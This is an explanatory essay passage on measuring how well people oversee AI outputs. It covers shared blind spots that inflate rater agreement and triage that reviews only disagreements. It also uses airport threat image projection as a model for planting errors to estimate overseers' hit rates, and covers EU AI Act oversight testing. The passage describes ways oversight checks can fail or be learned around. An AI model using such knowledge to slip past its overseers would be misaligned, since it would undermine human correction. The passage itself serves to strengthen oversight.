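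High agreement may even be a symptom of a shared blind spot. Suppose 20% of outputs are flawed, two raters each miss half of the flaws, and neither raises false alarms. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, is 0.44 if their misses are independent and 0.68 with the blind spot described above. Each rater is equally accurate in both cases, but the pair with the blind spot looks more reliable and catches fewer flaws. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes the same point about Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that clustered errors can raise.

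Disagreement is a poor way to choose what to review more closely. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) tested a triage system with two AI agents, and 57% of the system's errors occurred where the agents agreed. A person who reviewed only the disagreements would have missed those errors.

### Fictional threats in real luggage

Airports have long used planted errors to measure H continuously. Threat image projection (TIP) adds stored images of bombs, guns and knives to the X-rays of some passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4%. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image.

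Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with covert tests, in which auditors tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners whose hit rate for projected threats was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of catching a real item in the covert tests.

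But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for projected threats. One reason may be that some projections look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that about one projected threat in six lined up oddly with the items around it, which made it easier to spot. Yet they estimate that fixing this would raise the miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8% at the airport they studied. The difficulty of the covert tests matters too, since screeners did much worse on those the airport classed as complex.

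Hit rates on projected threats rose over the four years. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the stored images. Anyone who plants errors in AI outputs would face the same problem and would need to keep replacing old errors with new ones.

Measuring one person's ability also takes many planted items. When average hit rates were below 90%, about 100 projected threats per screener were enough for a rough comparison between screeners, but decisions with consequences for individuals required more. Someone who checks 1,000 AI outputs, 3% of which contain planted errors, would see only 30 outputs with planted errors. If they caught 80% of those, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points.

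Buser and colleagues could not get a usable false-alarm rate from TIP, because screeners reject many real bags for reasons other than a suspected threat, such as oversized bottles of liquid. A similar system for AI outputs should therefore include outputs known to be sound as well as planted errors.

### Testing oversight under the AI Act

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, has suggested TIP as a model for keeping people attentive when they oversee automated decisions. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) also recommends regular external audits of how much overseers depend on the system. It cites an audit that found police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases.

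That figure alone doesn't show whether the officers were good overseers, since a perfect overseer would do the same if the algorithm was right 95% of the time. Giving officers realistic test cases, some with wrong recommendations, would show how often they catch mistakes. In live use, a planted error would have to be removed before anyone acted on it, as a fictional bomb is in TIP.

Checklists can't supply this information. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions for employers based on the AI Act, such as whether the interface helps reduce automation bias and whether more than one person oversees each case. The questions are sensible, but a company could answer yes to both while its overseers missed nearly every unfair rejection.

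Langer, Lazar and Baum describe an empirical alternative to a checklist, in which overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs and correctly override them. Results from one setting may not apply to another, and it is unclear when to repeat the tests, for example after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, using empirical tests where a checklist gives no clear answer. A running measure like TIP would partly solve the problem of when to retest.

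According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law firm Cuatrecasas gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Even with H and F measured, regulators would still have to decide how good oversight must be. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that there is no ground truth for "safe enough". But if regulators choose what share of passed outputs may be flawed, they can work out the hit rate that requires. Suppose 5% of a system's outputs are flawed, overseers wrongly flag 10% of sound ones, and regulators want at most 1% of passed outputs to be flawed. The overseers would need to catch at least 83% of the flaws.
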